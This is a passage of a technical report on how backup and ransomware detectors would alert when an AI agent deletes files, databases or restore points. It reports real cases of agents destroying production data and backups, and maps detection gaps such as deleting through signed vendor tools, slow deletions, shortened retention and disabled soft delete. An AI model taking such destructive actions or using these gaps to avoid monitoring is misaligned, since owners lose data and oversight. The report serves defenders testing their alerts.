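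Ordinary scheduled snapshots and backups follow their own retention rules, so the data isn't necessarily lost. But if the agent has also deleted those, the locked snapshots may be the only copies left, and the owner has a few hours to realize it. Crane noticed the loss of PocketOS's database within minutes and Grigorev noticed his the same night, so either might have been in time. An owner probably wouldn't notice the loss of an unused archive or subtly wrong prices in a table that quickly.

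Azure Backup's ransomware safeguard has a similar weakness, because it does not stop restore points from expiring until there is an alert. In both products, if there is no alert, the owner gets neither a warning nor extra time to recover.

Since version 9.20.1, administrators can reduce the protection further by setting ARP/AI to take snapshots only when it detects an attack, or never. If it takes them only on detection, damage that doesn't look like ransomware leaves no ARP/AI snapshot, even for a few hours. NetApp warns that anyone who turns off ARP/AI snapshots entirely needs another form of backup.

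A longer retention period for the ordinary snapshots is a simple way to avoid depending on the detector.

### Deleting the whole volume

The snapshots are part of the volume they protect, so an agent that can't delete a locked snapshot might try to delete the whole volume, as the agent at PocketOS did on Railway. On ONTAP, it would first have to take the volume offline, which makes it unavailable to users. Ordinary administrators can use the delete command, according to NetApp's *volume delete*. The command asks for confirmation unless the user adds the "force" option.

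ARP/AI is unlikely to raise a ransomware alert when an agent takes a volume offline and then deletes it. It checks for suspicious data as applications write it, and deleting a volume doesn't involve writing data. It also doesn't support offline volumes, so it no longer monitors the volume by the time the agent deletes it.

After a normal deletion, ONTAP by default keeps the volume in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours, according to NetApp. Recovering the volume should also bring back the snapshots stored in it. However, AWS, which offers ONTAP as a cloud service, notes that deletion removes the volume's snapshot policy and access settings. If nobody restores the snapshot policy, ONTAP won't take scheduled snapshots of the recovered volume.

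A forced deletion is much worse. In NetApp's *Deleted volume not present in recovery-queue*, an administrator had used the "force" option, and the volume was missing from the queue even though its recovery period had not ended. Forced deletion also destroys an encrypted volume's key immediately, whereas normal deletion keeps the key for 24 hours. NetApp says the force option requires advanced privileges, so withholding those privileges from an agent protects the snapshots more than locking them does.

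ONTAP also has a stronger lock, which administrators set up separately. NetApp's *Lock an ONTAP snapshot for protection against ransomware attacks* calls a snapshot locked this way a tamperproof snapshot. A special clock determines when it expires. According to NetApp's *Is it possible to delete a SnapLock Compliance aggregate Volume*, nobody can delete a volume that contains an unexpired tamperproof snapshot. The exception is Cloud Volumes ONTAP, the cloud version, where an administrator can still delete the volume.

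NetApp documents this protection for tamperproof snapshots, not for those ARP/AI takes. matrixpost's *Protecting NetApp ONTAP Workloads with Autonomous Ransomware Protection (ARP)*, a guide based on a test system, describes the ARP/AI lock as an internal mechanism of the detector. The word "locked" in a list of snapshots therefore doesn't guarantee that they would survive the deletion of their volume. An owner who needs that guarantee should use tamperproof snapshots or keep a copy on another system.

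An agent with enough rights could also switch ARP/AI off. The command is ordinary, and an agent might use it for an innocent reason, such as freeing up space or stopping repeated false alarms. NetApp recommends requiring a second administrator to approve any request to disable or pause the detector or dismiss an alert. This would help only if the agent didn't have access to both administrators' accounts.

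### Published figures for misses and false alarms

The best published result for ARP/AI comes from a test by SE Labs, which evaluates security products. In September 2024, NetApp reported that the detector had achieved 99 percent accuracy with no false positives in the test, which simulated real working conditions. If there were no false positives, the remaining 1 percent must have been missed attacks.

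NetApp's February 2026 manual repeats the 99 percent figure for shared-file storage. Microsoft gives an accuracy of "up to 99%" for the version in Azure NetApp Files, a storage service it runs with NetApp's technology. "Up to" describes the best result, so it doesn't tell a customer what to expect on their own data. All these figures are for detecting ransomware, so they can't be used to estimate how often the software would detect an agent deleting a volume or changing records.

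A test with no false positives can also miss a false alarm rate that would matter in practice. If ARP/AI measures a volume every ten minutes, it makes 52,560 measurements a year. Even if only one in 10,000 led to a false alarm, a company with 100 volumes would get more than 500 false alarms a year, about five per volume. A test would need tens of thousands of measurements of normal activity to rule out such a rate.

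False alarms occur. Broadcom's *Troubleshooting NetApp Ransomware Alerts on VMware NFS Datastores* explains how to identify them on storage for virtual machines. NetApp's *ARP creates excessive snapshots with Attack Probability "None"* describes a case from June 2026 in which new file extensions caused ONTAP to take an "attack" snapshot about every 30 minutes, although it never classified the activity as an attack. These snapshots didn't count towards the usual limit of six, and the system kept each for at least 24 hours.

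Veeam lists several file types that its inline scan may wrongly mark as suspicious, including some Linux software packages, certain disk images and files protected with Windows' built-in encryption. Veeam doesn't give a rate for false alarms or missed attacks. The scan ignores data with the header of LZMA, a common compression format, to reduce false alarms. Administrators can also mark an event as a false positive.

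A false alarm can block new backups as well as waste an analyst's time. NetApp's *Unable to Delete Anti-Ransomware Snapshots Due to False Positive* describes a volume that had nearly filled up with locked snapshots after a false alarm. Nobody could delete them, which left too little room for new backups.

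## Alerts on file counts and backup size: Veeam, Commvault and Rubrik

Entropy detectors miss deleted files, but a backup program can detect deletion, even when nothing has been encrypted, by comparing the newest backup with earlier ones that still list the files. Veeam counts deleted files, Commvault compares file activity and backup sizes with recent averages, and Rubrik runs a machine-learning model on the list of changed files. All three can catch some accidents by AI agents, but only after the next backup runs, and they monitor the protected data rather than the backups.

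### Veeam's rule for deleted files

Veeam detects deleted files with a file index, which lists the files on a machine at the time of a backup. According to Veeam's *Multiple Deleted Files*, the program compares the newest index with an earlier one, usually from about a day before. It raises a malware event if at least 100 files with the same extension are missing from a volume and make up more than 50 percent of the files with that extension. The rule covers only the extensions on a built-in list, but administrators can edit the list and change both thresholds.

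The rule applies regardless of who deleted the files or how. But because a deletion has to pass both thresholds, the rule misses some serious losses. An agent could delete all 90 of a company's contracts without passing the file-count threshold, or 40,000 of 100,000 photos without passing the percentage threshold. Veeam's documentation for version 12.1 gave the thresholds as 25 files or 50 percent, so both losses should have raised an event in that version. The current, stricter rule presumably causes fewer false alarms.

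One user's test suggests that the rule can also miss a deletion that passes both thresholds. In *Testing Malware Detection*, Westermann describes putting 5,000 PDF files on an empty Linux machine in January 2024, running several backups, then packing the files into an encrypted ZIP archive and deleting the originals. The next backup set off the inline scan's encryption warning but no alert about deleted files, although indexing and detection were both on.

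The thread ends with a Veeam product manager asking how much time had passed between the backups. Timing could explain the result. If all the backups ran within 25 hours and the earliest was from before the PDFs arrived, Veeam would have compared two indexes that contained no PDFs. This is a guess, but testing the rule with files that have been on the machine for more than a day would avoid the possible problem.

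### Commvault's baselines

Commvault compares each machine with its own history. Commvault's *Monitoring Anomalies* describes a rule that counts the files created, changed, renamed or deleted between backups and flags a count more than three standard deviations above the baseline.

Suppose a file server normally loses 40 files a night, with a standard deviation of 20. The limit is then 40 + 3 × 20 = 100 files. A build server, which compiles software, deletes temporary files all day. It might lose 5,000 a night with a standard deviation of 1,000, so its limit would be 8,000. If an agent accidentally deleted 2,000 files, the rule would flag it on the file server but probably not on the build server.

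If the counts followed a bell curve, a server operating normally would exceed the limit about once in 740 nights. For a company with 100 servers, that is about one false alarm a week. The true rate is probably higher, because real file counts are less regular: people clean up old projects and programs install updates.

Commvault's other rule checks the size of incremental backups, which copy only what has changed since the previous backup. It flags a backup that is more than 40 percent larger or 50 percent smaller than the average of the last ten. The only databases it supports are PostgreSQL and Google's BigQuery, for which it can use the last ten full backups instead. Commvault's *Threat Detection*, which covers the company's cloud service, gives the same thresholds but does not list databases.

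The lower limit can miss deletions. If an agent deletes an archive that nobody edits, the next incremental backup is about the same size as usual, because the archive wasn't adding anything to it. The average also adjusts quickly. If a faulty job adds 30 percent to every night's backup, the size stays under the upper limit, and after ten backups the extra data is part of the baseline.

Veeam ONE, a separate monitoring product from Veeam, has a similar alarm. By default, it checks the last three incremental backups. Veeam lists a warning for sizes above 150 percent or below 80 percent of the usual level, and an error above 200 percent or below 70 percent. The alarm therefore reacts to smaller drops than Commvault's rule, but it takes a larger increase to trigger it.

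### Rubrik's two stages

Reading every changed file to calculate its entropy takes a lot of computing power, and most snapshots contain few changes. Annen, Wu and Saini (2022), in *Anomaly and Ransomware Detection*, a patent granted to Rubrik, therefore propose checking the list of changes first:

1. The backup system takes a snapshot and lists its files, with details such as their paths and sizes.
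2. It compares this list with the previous snapshot's and records which files are new, changed or missing.
3. A neural network receives statistics from this record, such as the number of deleted files and the number with suspicious names, and predicts whether the changes are abnormal.
4. Only if they are, the system reads the new and changed files and calculates their entropy, for example from the first 512 bytes of each.
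5. A simpler statistical model uses the entropy values and some of the file statistics to predict whether ransomware has encrypted anything.

This order helps detect deletion. The neural network takes the number of deleted files as an input, so it can flag a mass deletion as abnormal before the system measures entropy. The entropy scan can't confirm the deletion, but the patent's diagram shows the neural network's prediction going to the user interface separately, so an owner could get an alert about unusual changes without an alert about encryption.

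The order does not help with overwriting, because if an agent changes many records in one database file, the list shows only one changed file. The system will probably never examine that file's contents.

The training method is also geared toward detecting ransomware. Real infections are rare in backup data, so Annen and colleagues create examples by mixing lines from a normal list of changes with lines from a list that ransomware produced. Some ransomware writes an encrypted copy of each file and then deletes the original, so the model should learn to treat mass deletion as suspicious. It may be less likely to flag an agent that deletes files without creating any. The design in the patent may also differ from the product Rubrik sells.

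Rubrik's product documents are less specific. A data sheet from Rubrik (2018) lists file change rates, abnormal system sizes and changes in entropy among the signs its software compares with each machine's baseline. Rubrik's developer page *Threat Analytics* adds that the software scans snapshots automatically, but the page gives no thresholds.

In December 2025, Rubrik (2025) announced a new way to recognize ransomware by the extensions it adds to file names. The software calculates a score based on whether existing files have gained an extension, how many did so in a short time, and how rare the extension is. This could help against a program like ENCFORGE. It does little against plain deletion, since Rubrik describes the analysis as "tuned specifically for data encryption patterns". Customers can test how the software reacts to deletion by deleting a few thousand test files and waiting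 for the next snapshot.

### Three accidents on one server

Suppose the file server from the Commvault example holds 10,000 Word documents on one volume, as well as a database. Its nightly backup starts at 2 a.m. and copies 50 GB on average. At 9 a.m., an agent does one of three things by mistake: it deletes 6,000 of the documents, rewrites a 5 GB database table with wrong values, or deletes all the server's restore points.

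| Rule | 6,000 documents deleted | 5 GB table rewritten | Restore points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veeam, deleted files | Fires after the 2 a.m. backup | Silent | Silent |
| Commvault, file activity | Fires after the 2 a.m. backup | Silent | Silent |
| Commvault, backup size | Silent | Silent | Silent, unless it counts a new full backup |
| Veeam ONE, backup size | Silent | Silent | Silent, unless it counts a new full backup |
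| Rubrik, change analysis | Probably fires after the next snapshot | Probably silent | Probably silent |

The 6,000 deleted documents, 60 percent of the total, pass both of Veeam's thresholds and far exceed Commvault's limit of 100. A mixture of file types would not usually hide the deletion from Veeam, because at least one type must have lost 60 percent or more of its files. That type would still have to be on Veeam's list and account for at least 100 of the deleted files.

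The size rules don't trigger an alert, because the next backup still copies about 50 GB. Commvault's limit is 25 GB, and Veeam ONE would warn below 40 GB. Later backups might trigger an alert if the deleted documents used to account for much of the daily change.

As with the inline scan, the alerts arrive at least 17 hours late, but the previous night's restore point still contains the documents, except for any changes made that morning. A late alert is good enough if it arrives before that restore point expires. With default settings, NetApp's automatic ARP/AI snapshots from before the deletion would already be gone.

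Rewriting the table adds at most 5 GB to the next backup, or perhaps 10 GB if the database also logs the changes. Even 60 GB is below Commvault's 70 GB limit and Veeam ONE's 75 GB limit. No files have disappeared, and the database files change every day anyway.

The same mistake might trigger an alert on a quieter server. If the average backup were 10 GB, an extra 5 GB would be a 50 percent increase, and Commvault would flag it. An extra 5 GB exceeds the 40 percent limit only if the average is below 12.5 GB. The rule therefore tends to miss errors on the busiest databases, which may also be the most important.

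Deleting the restore points changes nothing on the server itself, so neither the inline scan nor the rules that count files trigger an alert.

A size rule might raise an alert by accident, because with no earlier backup to build on, the program has to copy the whole server again, which could be many times the usual 50 GB. But both products describe their size rules for file servers in terms of incremental backups, so the rules may ignore a full one. Any alert would only report an unusually large backup, long after the restore points had gone.

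The worst case is an agent that deletes both the documents and the restore points. Veeam may still report the missing documents after the 2 a.m. backup, but the owner will have nothing to restore them from.

### When the whole machine is gone

PocketOS lost an entire volume, and Grigorev lost an entire database. After such a loss, there may be no new backup to compare with the old ones. What the backup program reports then depends on how the administrator chose the machines to back up.

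If the administrator listed a deleted machine by name, its backup fails. Veeam (2011) documents error messages such as "Cannot find VM" (virtual machine). In Commvault, the machine's own backup fails and the larger job ends as "completed with errors", according to Commvault's *Deleted or Deconfigured Clients for VM-Centric Operations*. These reports are useful, but full disks and network problems also cause backups to fail, so a failed job doesn't show that someone deleted the machine. People also disable jobs that keep failing. CarlosEsteves, a user on Veeam's forum, disabled a job for servers that no longer existed because it would "fail daily".

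If the job covers every machine on a host, a deleted machine may drop out of it. In *Treating notifications "xxxx is no longer processed by this job" as alarms*, cosmik (2022) describes this happening after removing some test machines. Veeam kept reporting successful backups and added one line to the job's report for each missing machine. cosmik had turned off emails about successful jobs and found the line by accident. The report would have looked the same if an agent had deleted production machines.

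The backup program may later delete the missing machine's backups too. Veeam's *Retention Policy for Deleted Items* describes an optional setting that removes the backups of machines that a job no longer processes. Veeam strongly recommends waiting at least seven days before removal, and it keeps the data indefinitely if the setting is off. By default, Commvault deconfigures a virtual machine 24 hours after it drops out of backups. A separate retention setting determines how long Commvault then keeps the machine's backups.

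If a Veeam job covers a whole host and is set to remove a deleted machine's backups after seven days, an agent that deletes a machine also causes Veeam to delete its backups a week later. The only warning may be one line in the report of a successful job. An owner who uses this setting should choose a delay long enough for someone to notice that the machine is gone, which could take months for a rarely used server.

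An alarm for missing backups is more reliable than an alarm for failed jobs. Veeam ONE has missing-backup alarms for several kinds of machines, which go off after more than 24 hours without a new backup. They may not work once a machine has disappeared from its host, so this is worth testing. Veritas' *Important configuration, components and features of NetBackup Anomaly Detection* describes an extension called "Client Offline" that detects failed backups of machines under attack. Veritas presents it as a tool against malware that encrypts data, so it may not help with a machine that an agent has deleted. A simpler check is to count the machines in each night's backup and raise an alert when the number falls.

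### Settings that leave the detectors inactive

Veeam 13 turns on file activity analysis by default, but Veeam's *Configuring Guest Indexing Data Scan* explains that administrators must also enable file indexing for each backup job. Without an index, the program has no list of files to compare, even though detection appears to be on.

Veeam ONE raises an error if someone disables the analysis. That alarm covers the analysis setting, so an administrator should check separately that each important job creates an index.

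Encrypting backups can also disable the detector. According to Veeam's *File System Activity Analysis*, updated in August 2026, the detector can analyze data including file shares and object storage, but the backups must come from version 13.1 or later and be unencrypted. Encryption keeps thieves from reading stolen backups, so an owner may have to choose between that protection and alerts on deleted files.

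Commvault requires administrators to assign a machine to a plan that includes threat scanning. The file activity rule also needs a particular index version. For file servers, *Threat Indicators* states that the size rule works only with deduplication, which stores repeated data once, and only after at least ten incremental backups. With nightly backups, a new server therefore gets no size alerts for well over a week, and a test environment that exists for only a few days never gets any.

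Rubrik's analysis runs without any action from the user, but it depends on the backup and indexing jobs that come before it. The dashboard in *visibility into the attack*, Rubrik's guide to a training exercise, shows how many backup, indexing and analysis jobs succeeded in the past 24 hours. An administrator should check all three, because a successful backup may not have been analyzed.

### False alarms from ordinary deletion

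Programs delete large numbers of files for harmless reasons. A user called doktornotor reported in early 2025, in the Veeam forum thread *Veeam 12.1 & Suspicious files*, that clearing the cache of Chrome or Edge reliably set off an alert. One cache folder in the log had 1,372 new files and 1,256 missing ones. Uninstalling a single program also set off an alert, and Veeam's own software appeared in the logs because it had deleted its old files. The alerts came back after doktornotor marked the machines as clean, so the user switched the feature off.

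doktornotor blamed "mass deletion" for the browser alert, but the message warned that too many files had been renamed, so the alert may not have come from the rule on deleted files. Veeam's *Multiple Extension Changes* describes a separate rule that can trigger when at least 200 files have a new extension. The two rules share an index and a settings page, so a user annoyed by one may well turn off both.

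A Veeam executive replied that the feature had helped stop many real attacks, including one on a large manufacturer. He named no customers, and stopping attackers is a different task from noticing an agent's mistake. In response to the complaints, Veeam excluded several Chrome cache folders and its own files from the analysis. Another user who had complained about false alarms rebuilt the backup server and later reported a week without any.

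Veeam makes the rule less sensitive each time an administrator marks an event as a false positive, raising the percentage threshold by five points, up to 90. After three false alarms the threshold is 65 percent, and deleting 6,000 of 10,000 documents no longer causes an alert. At 90 percent, an agent could delete 9,000 of them without causing one. An administrator can keep the threshold for the documents unchanged by excluding the folder that causes the false alarms. According to a user in the same forum thread, exclusions in version 12.3 applied to every machine, so it is safer to exclude a browser's cache than a general folder such as "Temp".

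Size alarms can be even noisier. In *Optimizing suspicious incremental backup size alarm*, Fann describes a company with more than 1,000 virtual machines where Veeam ONE produced thousands of red flags a day. A Veeam employee explained that the alarm uses "simple math" on the latest three restore points, so routine changes can trigger it. Monday's backup, for example, is often larger than the weekend's because people are back at work. He suggested setting separate alarms for different types of jobs and keeping small file servers and huge databases in separate jobs.

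## Alerts on the deletion of backups themselves

Rules that count files or compare backup sizes don't trigger when an agent deletes only restore points. Other detectors look for that deletion directly, in a record of deleted files or in a cloud provider's audit log. An agent with valid credentials can set them off because they don't depend on a break-in or on encryption. But backup systems delete old restore points every day, so a harmful deletion can be hard to pick out. Most of these alerts also arrive only after a restore point is gone.

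### Backup files deleted from a shell

Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, publishes its detection rules. One of them, *Third-party Backup Files Deleted via Unexpected Process*, raises an alert when a program on a Windows machine deletes a file with an extension that Veeam or Veritas Backup Exec uses for backups, unless the program belongs to the backup product. The rule treats a program as part of Veeam only if it runs from a standard Windows or program folder and has a valid signature from Veeam.

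Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on its backup server. The agent finds a folder of large Veeam files and deletes them with PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool. PowerShell isn't signed by Veeam, so the rule should fire. Using an administrator's account doesn't change this, because the rule doesn't check which account deleted the files.

The agent could also delete the backups through Veeam's console or commands. The files would then be removed by Veeam's signed program, which the rule excludes. Elastic could hardly drop this exclusion, because Veeam removes expired backups the same way and the rule would fire constantly. An agent could avoid detection this way without trying to, since a careful administrator would delete backups through Veeam and a competent agent may well do the same.

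Elastic warns that people who clean up backup files by hand will cause false alarms, and suggests making exceptions for particular combinations of account and program. An exception for an administrator who uses PowerShell also covers any agent that runs PowerShell under that administrator's account. Giving the agent its own account keeps the exception from covering it.

### AWS logs deletions but leaves most alerts to the customer

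AWS Backup, Amazon's central backup service, stores backups, which it calls recovery points, in containers called vaults. CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log, records every call to the service and is active from the day a customer opens an account, according to AWS (2025). The log entry for a deletion lists the recovery point, its vault, who made the request, the IP address and the time.

CloudTrail's free event history goes back 90 days. An owner who discovers after four months that an archive's backups are gone can no longer look up who deleted them, unless the company had set CloudTrail to copy its log to storage. Mandiant recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days, although its main concern is intruders who stay for years.

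A log entry doesn't notify anyone, but AWS Backup also sends events to EventBridge, a service that forwards them to other programs. AWS says these events cover changes to recovery points, vaults and backup plans. The customer still has to write the rule that turns an event into an email. AWS gives manual backup deletion as an example in a blog post about such alarms.

Elastic's customers can use ready-made rules. The rule in Elastic's *AWS Backup Recovery Point Deleted* fires whenever anyone other than an AWS service successfully deletes a recovery point. Elastic's *AWS Backup Vault Deleted or Vault Lock Removed* (2026) covers deleted vaults and the removal of Vault Lock, AWS's form of immutability. Someone with enough rights can remove a lock in governance mode, but nobody can remove one in compliance mode. Removing a lock is a separate step from deleting the recovery points, so an alert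 about the removal can arrive while they still exist.

Both rules count only successful operations, so neither fires when an agent tries and fails to delete a protected recovery point. That failure would be a good moment to stop the agent, before it finds an unprotected recovery point.

The rules also exclude actions by AWS services, because AWS Backup routinely deletes recovery points when their retention period ends. If an agent shortens that period, AWS Backup will delete the recovery points on the new date and neither rule will fire. CloudTrail records the change, so an owner can write a separate rule for it.

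### Azure's default alerts depend on the vault

Azure Backup has built-in security alerts that customers can't turn off. According to Microsoft, they cover deleted backup data, disabled soft delete and shortened retention periods. Another alert covers the disabling of multi-user authorization, which requires a second person to approve sensitive operations. This is a better starting point than on AWS, where the customer has to build or install the equivalent.

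However, the deletion alert doesn't always appear when it would be useful. Its timing depends on which of Azure's two types of vault holds the backup and on soft delete, which keeps deleted backups for 14 days by default, according to Microsoft's *Enable soft delete and immutable vaults*. Recovery Services vaults mainly hold backups of virtual machines and the databases on them, while Backup vaults hold backups of other resources, such as managed disks.

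| Vault and setting | When the deletion alert appears | Can soft delete still recover the backup? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery Services vault, soft delete on | At the deletion | Yes, for 14 days by default |
| Recovery Services vault, soft delete off | Never | No |
| Backup vault, soft delete on | When Azure permanently removes the backup | No longer |
| Backup vault, soft delete off | At the deletion | No |

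Only the first combination gives the owner both an alert and time to act on it. In a Backup vault with soft delete, the owner has two weeks to recover a deleted backup but gets the alert only when that period ends. Another Azure alert warns of permanent removal two days in advance, but Microsoft lists it only for virtual machines and for SQL and SAP HANA databases. Owners of Backup vaults should therefore create their own alert from Azure's activity log, which records the deletion when it happens.

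When someone disables soft delete in a Recovery Services vault, the resulting alert may be the last one before the backups are deleted. Microsoft's *Monitoring Azure Backup workloads* says that, in an older version of the alerts, customers get a single alert when soft delete is turned off and none for the deletions that follow. An agent might turn off soft delete for an innocent reason, such as finishing the removal of an old vault. The built-in alert is easier to interpret than the activity log, which a user on Microsoft Q&A found records the change only as a general write to the vault's configuration.

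Customers in five regions, including North Europe and East US 2, can no longer turn off soft delete for Recovery Services vaults in the Azure portal. Microsoft is previewing the same restriction in its other public regions. For Backup vaults, the preview covers only three regions. These descriptions refer to the portal, but an agent is more likely to use the command line or the API, so customers should test whether the restriction applies there too.

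Administrators can miss an alert that appears only in the portal. Azure's older alerts emailed a subscription's owners and administrators about certain destructive operations even if nobody had set up notifications. The newer alerts send email only if the customer creates a rule for it, according to Microsoft's *Manage Azure Monitor based alerts for Azure Backup*. Microsoft scheduled the older alerts to be retired on March 31, 2026, so a company that relied on the automatic emails and never created a rule may have lost its only notification.

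Azure also sends no backup-failure alert when a job fails because the virtual machine no longer exists. For the older alerts, Microsoft reasoned that a user who deletes a machine sees the result immediately and doesn't need a notification. That reasoning fails when an agent deletes the machine, because the owner may not see the result.

Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's threat-detection product, adds little that is specific to backups. Its alert on high-risk operations has medium severity and is still in preview, and Microsoft doesn't say which operations it covers. Microsoft listed this alert for the Storm-0501 attack, along with a more specific one for suspicious backup deletion. Elastic's *Azure Recovery Services Resource Deleted* describes a medium-severity rule that searches Azure's activity log for deleted Recovery Services resources.

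### What is usual for a shared identity

An administrator and an agent use the same command to delete a recovery point, so some detectors compare the deletion with what the same identity has done before. GuardDuty, AWS's optional threat-detection service, does this with a machine-learning model. According to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*, the model evaluates all API requests in an account and considers factors such as the user, the location and the operation. GuardDuty reports an unusual request with high severity if it is of a kind attackers use to disrupt systems or destroy data. AWS's examples include deleting a security group and updating a user, but no AWS Backup operation, so GuardDuty may not treat the deletion of a recovery point as one of these requests.

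GuardDuty's reports also show how often a user normally does something. AWS calls behavior frequent if it happens daily or weekly, infrequent if it happens a few times a month, and rare if it happens less than once a month.

Suppose a developer lets an agent use her access key on her laptop. GuardDuty can't tell the two apart by user or location. The agent's first deletion of a recovery point is still unusual if she has never deleted one, but if she clears out old ones every Friday, deletion is already frequent behavior for that key. The agent's activity also becomes part of her baseline, so an agent that deletes things every day makes a later theft of her key harder to notice.

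Malicious deletions are even harder to detect when they come from a pipeline role that deletes resources every day. Detection depends heavily on how a rule defines "usual". Elastic's rule for AWS fired on every deletion until Elastic revised it in September 2026. According to Elastic's *AWS Backup Recovery Point Deleted by Unusual User* (2026), it now fires only when an identity deletes from a particular vault for the first time in five days.

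Suppose a pipeline deletes one old recovery point from a vault every night. On Thursday afternoon, an agent uses the pipeline's role to delete the remaining 400. The original rule would have raised up to 100 alerts each time the rule ran, but the revised rule raises none because the role deleted something from the same vault the night before. If the pipeline ran only on Sundays, the revised rule would fire every week, and the company would probably exempt the role.

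The revised rule checks each vault separately, so the owner can fix much of this problem by keeping production and test backups in different vaults. If the pipeline normally deletes only from the test vault, its first deletion from the production vault triggers the rule. Giving each agent its own identity also helps, because the agent then doesn't inherit a developer's or pipeline's history.

However, a new identity has no history for a detector to learn from. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS Backup recovery point deletion* gives a 30-day training period for its detector and rates the alert "Informational". Analysts tend to read informational alerts last, if at all, so a company that relies on this one should raise its priority for production vaults.

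Some of Microsoft's preview alerts look for a change in the tools an account uses instead of the operations it performs. One fires if an account that doesn't normally use PowerShell starts a suspicious session with it, and another does the same for the Azure portal. A developer who works in the portal and lends the account to an agent that uses PowerShell would cause that kind of change. But both alerts also require actions that could help an attacker keep access, and deleting a backup doesn't do that.

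### Counting deletions

Mandiant advises defenders to look for departures from established baselines, including "anomalous bulk API operations". A baseline for the number of deletions works even for an identity that deletes something every day. For example, a pipeline role that normally deletes one recovery point a night stands out when it deletes 400. Elastic has a rule of this kind for Azure restore point collections, and CloudTrail's optional Insights feature reports unusual activity.

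But an agent can destroy backups with only a few calls. PocketOS's agent needed one. A server with seven nightly restore points can lose them all in seven calls, which may be fewer than a pipeline normally makes in a morning. An agent that deletes one restore point an hour would also stay below most limits.

Counting the remaining restore points avoids these problems. If the policy requires 30 and only 12 exist, something is wrong, however slowly the others disappeared. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions*, Azure can send the necessary data at least once a day to Log Analytics, its log search service. A check based on that data could detect the loss a day late, but that is soon enough to act within a 14-day recovery period.

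### Alert delays and recovery windows

| Source of the alert | Published delay |
|---|---|
| Elastic's rule for backup files | Runs every 5 minutes |
| AWS Backup events | Sent every 5 minutes, without a guarantee |
| CloudTrail log files | About 5 minutes on average, without a guarantee |
| CloudTrail Insights | Usually within 30 minutes |
| GuardDuty, new type of finding | Within 5 minutes |
| Azure's built-in alerts | Described as instant |
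| Alerts from Azure Log Analytics | 20 to 30 minutes for the data to arrive |

These delays can add up. Elastic's AWS rules need the CloudTrail log, which arrives after about five minutes, and the next run can be up to five minutes after that. AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files* adds that Insights can take up to 36 hours to produce its first results after a customer turns it on. AWS's five-minute figure for GuardDuty covers the notification but not the analysis before it. GuardDuty groups repeats of a finding it has already reported and by default sends them every six hours. AWS's *Processing GuardDuty findings with Amazon EventBridge* explains how to shorten this interval to 15 minutes and notes that nobody receives a notification until the customer creates an EventBridge rule.

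The API call that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. At that rate, an agent could make 33 calls in a row before an alert that takes five minutes to arrive, and 200 before one that takes 30 minutes. Elastic describes the deletion of an AWS recovery point as permanent, so an alert can only help save the recovery points that the agent hasn't deleted yet. In the June attack on Azure storage accounts, which involved more than 100 attempts in about seven minutes, an alert after five minutes would have come after roughly 70 percent of the attempts. To stop the rest, a program would have had to revoke the credential automatically.

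A recovery window changes the value of the same alert:

| When someone reads the alert | Deletion is final | 48-hour window, as on Railway | 14-day window, Azure's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | Too late | Almost 48 hours left | Almost 14 days left |
| After 30 minutes | Too late | 47.5 hours left | Almost 14 days left |
| After a weekend (65 hours) | Too late | 17 hours too late | More than 11 days left |
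| After 15 days | Too late | 13 days too late | 1 day too late |

If deleted backups can be recovered for 48 hours, an alert that arrives after five minutes instead of 30 saves less than 1 percent of that window. It matters much more whether the alert reaches a person before the window closes. A company with no one on duty at weekends gains more from extending the window from 48 hours to 14 days than from a faster detector. Azure customers can extend it to 180 days.

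Soft delete leaves a window for recovering deleted backups, but if an agent's credentials let it turn off soft delete before deleting the backups, every alert comes too late. An agent that needs to delete old backups should therefore not have permission to change the vault's settings.

### Druva's claims about detecting agents

The backup company Druva makes two claims about such deletions that seem to conflict. It says that when an agent with valid credentials deletes data, the logs show a valid user performing standard operations, with no malware and no outside IP address. It also says its monitoring service can recognize a mass deletion within nine seconds as abnormal, lock down the system and preserve backups.

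Both claims can be true, because each log entry may look ordinary while the number of entries, their speed or their target is unusual. The first claim fairly describes a single deletion by an agent that shares its owner's identity and location, but it is too pessimistic about production vaults from which that identity has never deleted anything.

The second claim depends on Druva's statement that "no legitimate business process triggers a mass-deletion event" so quickly. This is wrong as a general rule, because companies use Terraform to remove whole test environments at once. NetApp also warns that some development systems delete hundreds of thousands of files within seconds. A service that locked down every fast deletion would interrupt this work.

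Druva's example also fits the claim poorly. It describes a software company, apparently PocketOS, that lost its database and backups in nine seconds. A single call lasted those nine seconds, so there was no burst to count. Druva adds that the company had no other way to recover the deleted backups, but Railway recovered the missing data two days later.

Druva, which sells backup storage outside the customer's own cloud account, makes a stronger case for that storage than for monitoring. If the agent's credentials don't work on the backup system, the backups survive whether or not an alert arrives. Druva itself says the aim shouldn't be to react faster than a deletion that takes seconds.

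Druva cites no test in which its service stopped an agent from deleting backups. Elastic's descriptions of its rules list likely causes of false alarms but give no detection rates. NetApp's ransomware detector does have a published result from SE Labs, but it covers encryption, not backup deletion.

A company can test its alerts by having an agent delete expendable backups under three identities: one created for the agent, a developer's account and a pipeline role that deletes things daily. Under each one, the agent could delete a single restore point, then many at once, then one an hour. In each of the nine runs, the company should record when an alert appeared, when it reached a person and whether the restore points were still recoverable by then. It should also run the pipeline's normal cleanup to count false alarms. The developer's account and the pipeline role need at least a month of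 ordinary activity beforehand, because Palo Alto Networks' detector takes 30 days to learn what is normal.
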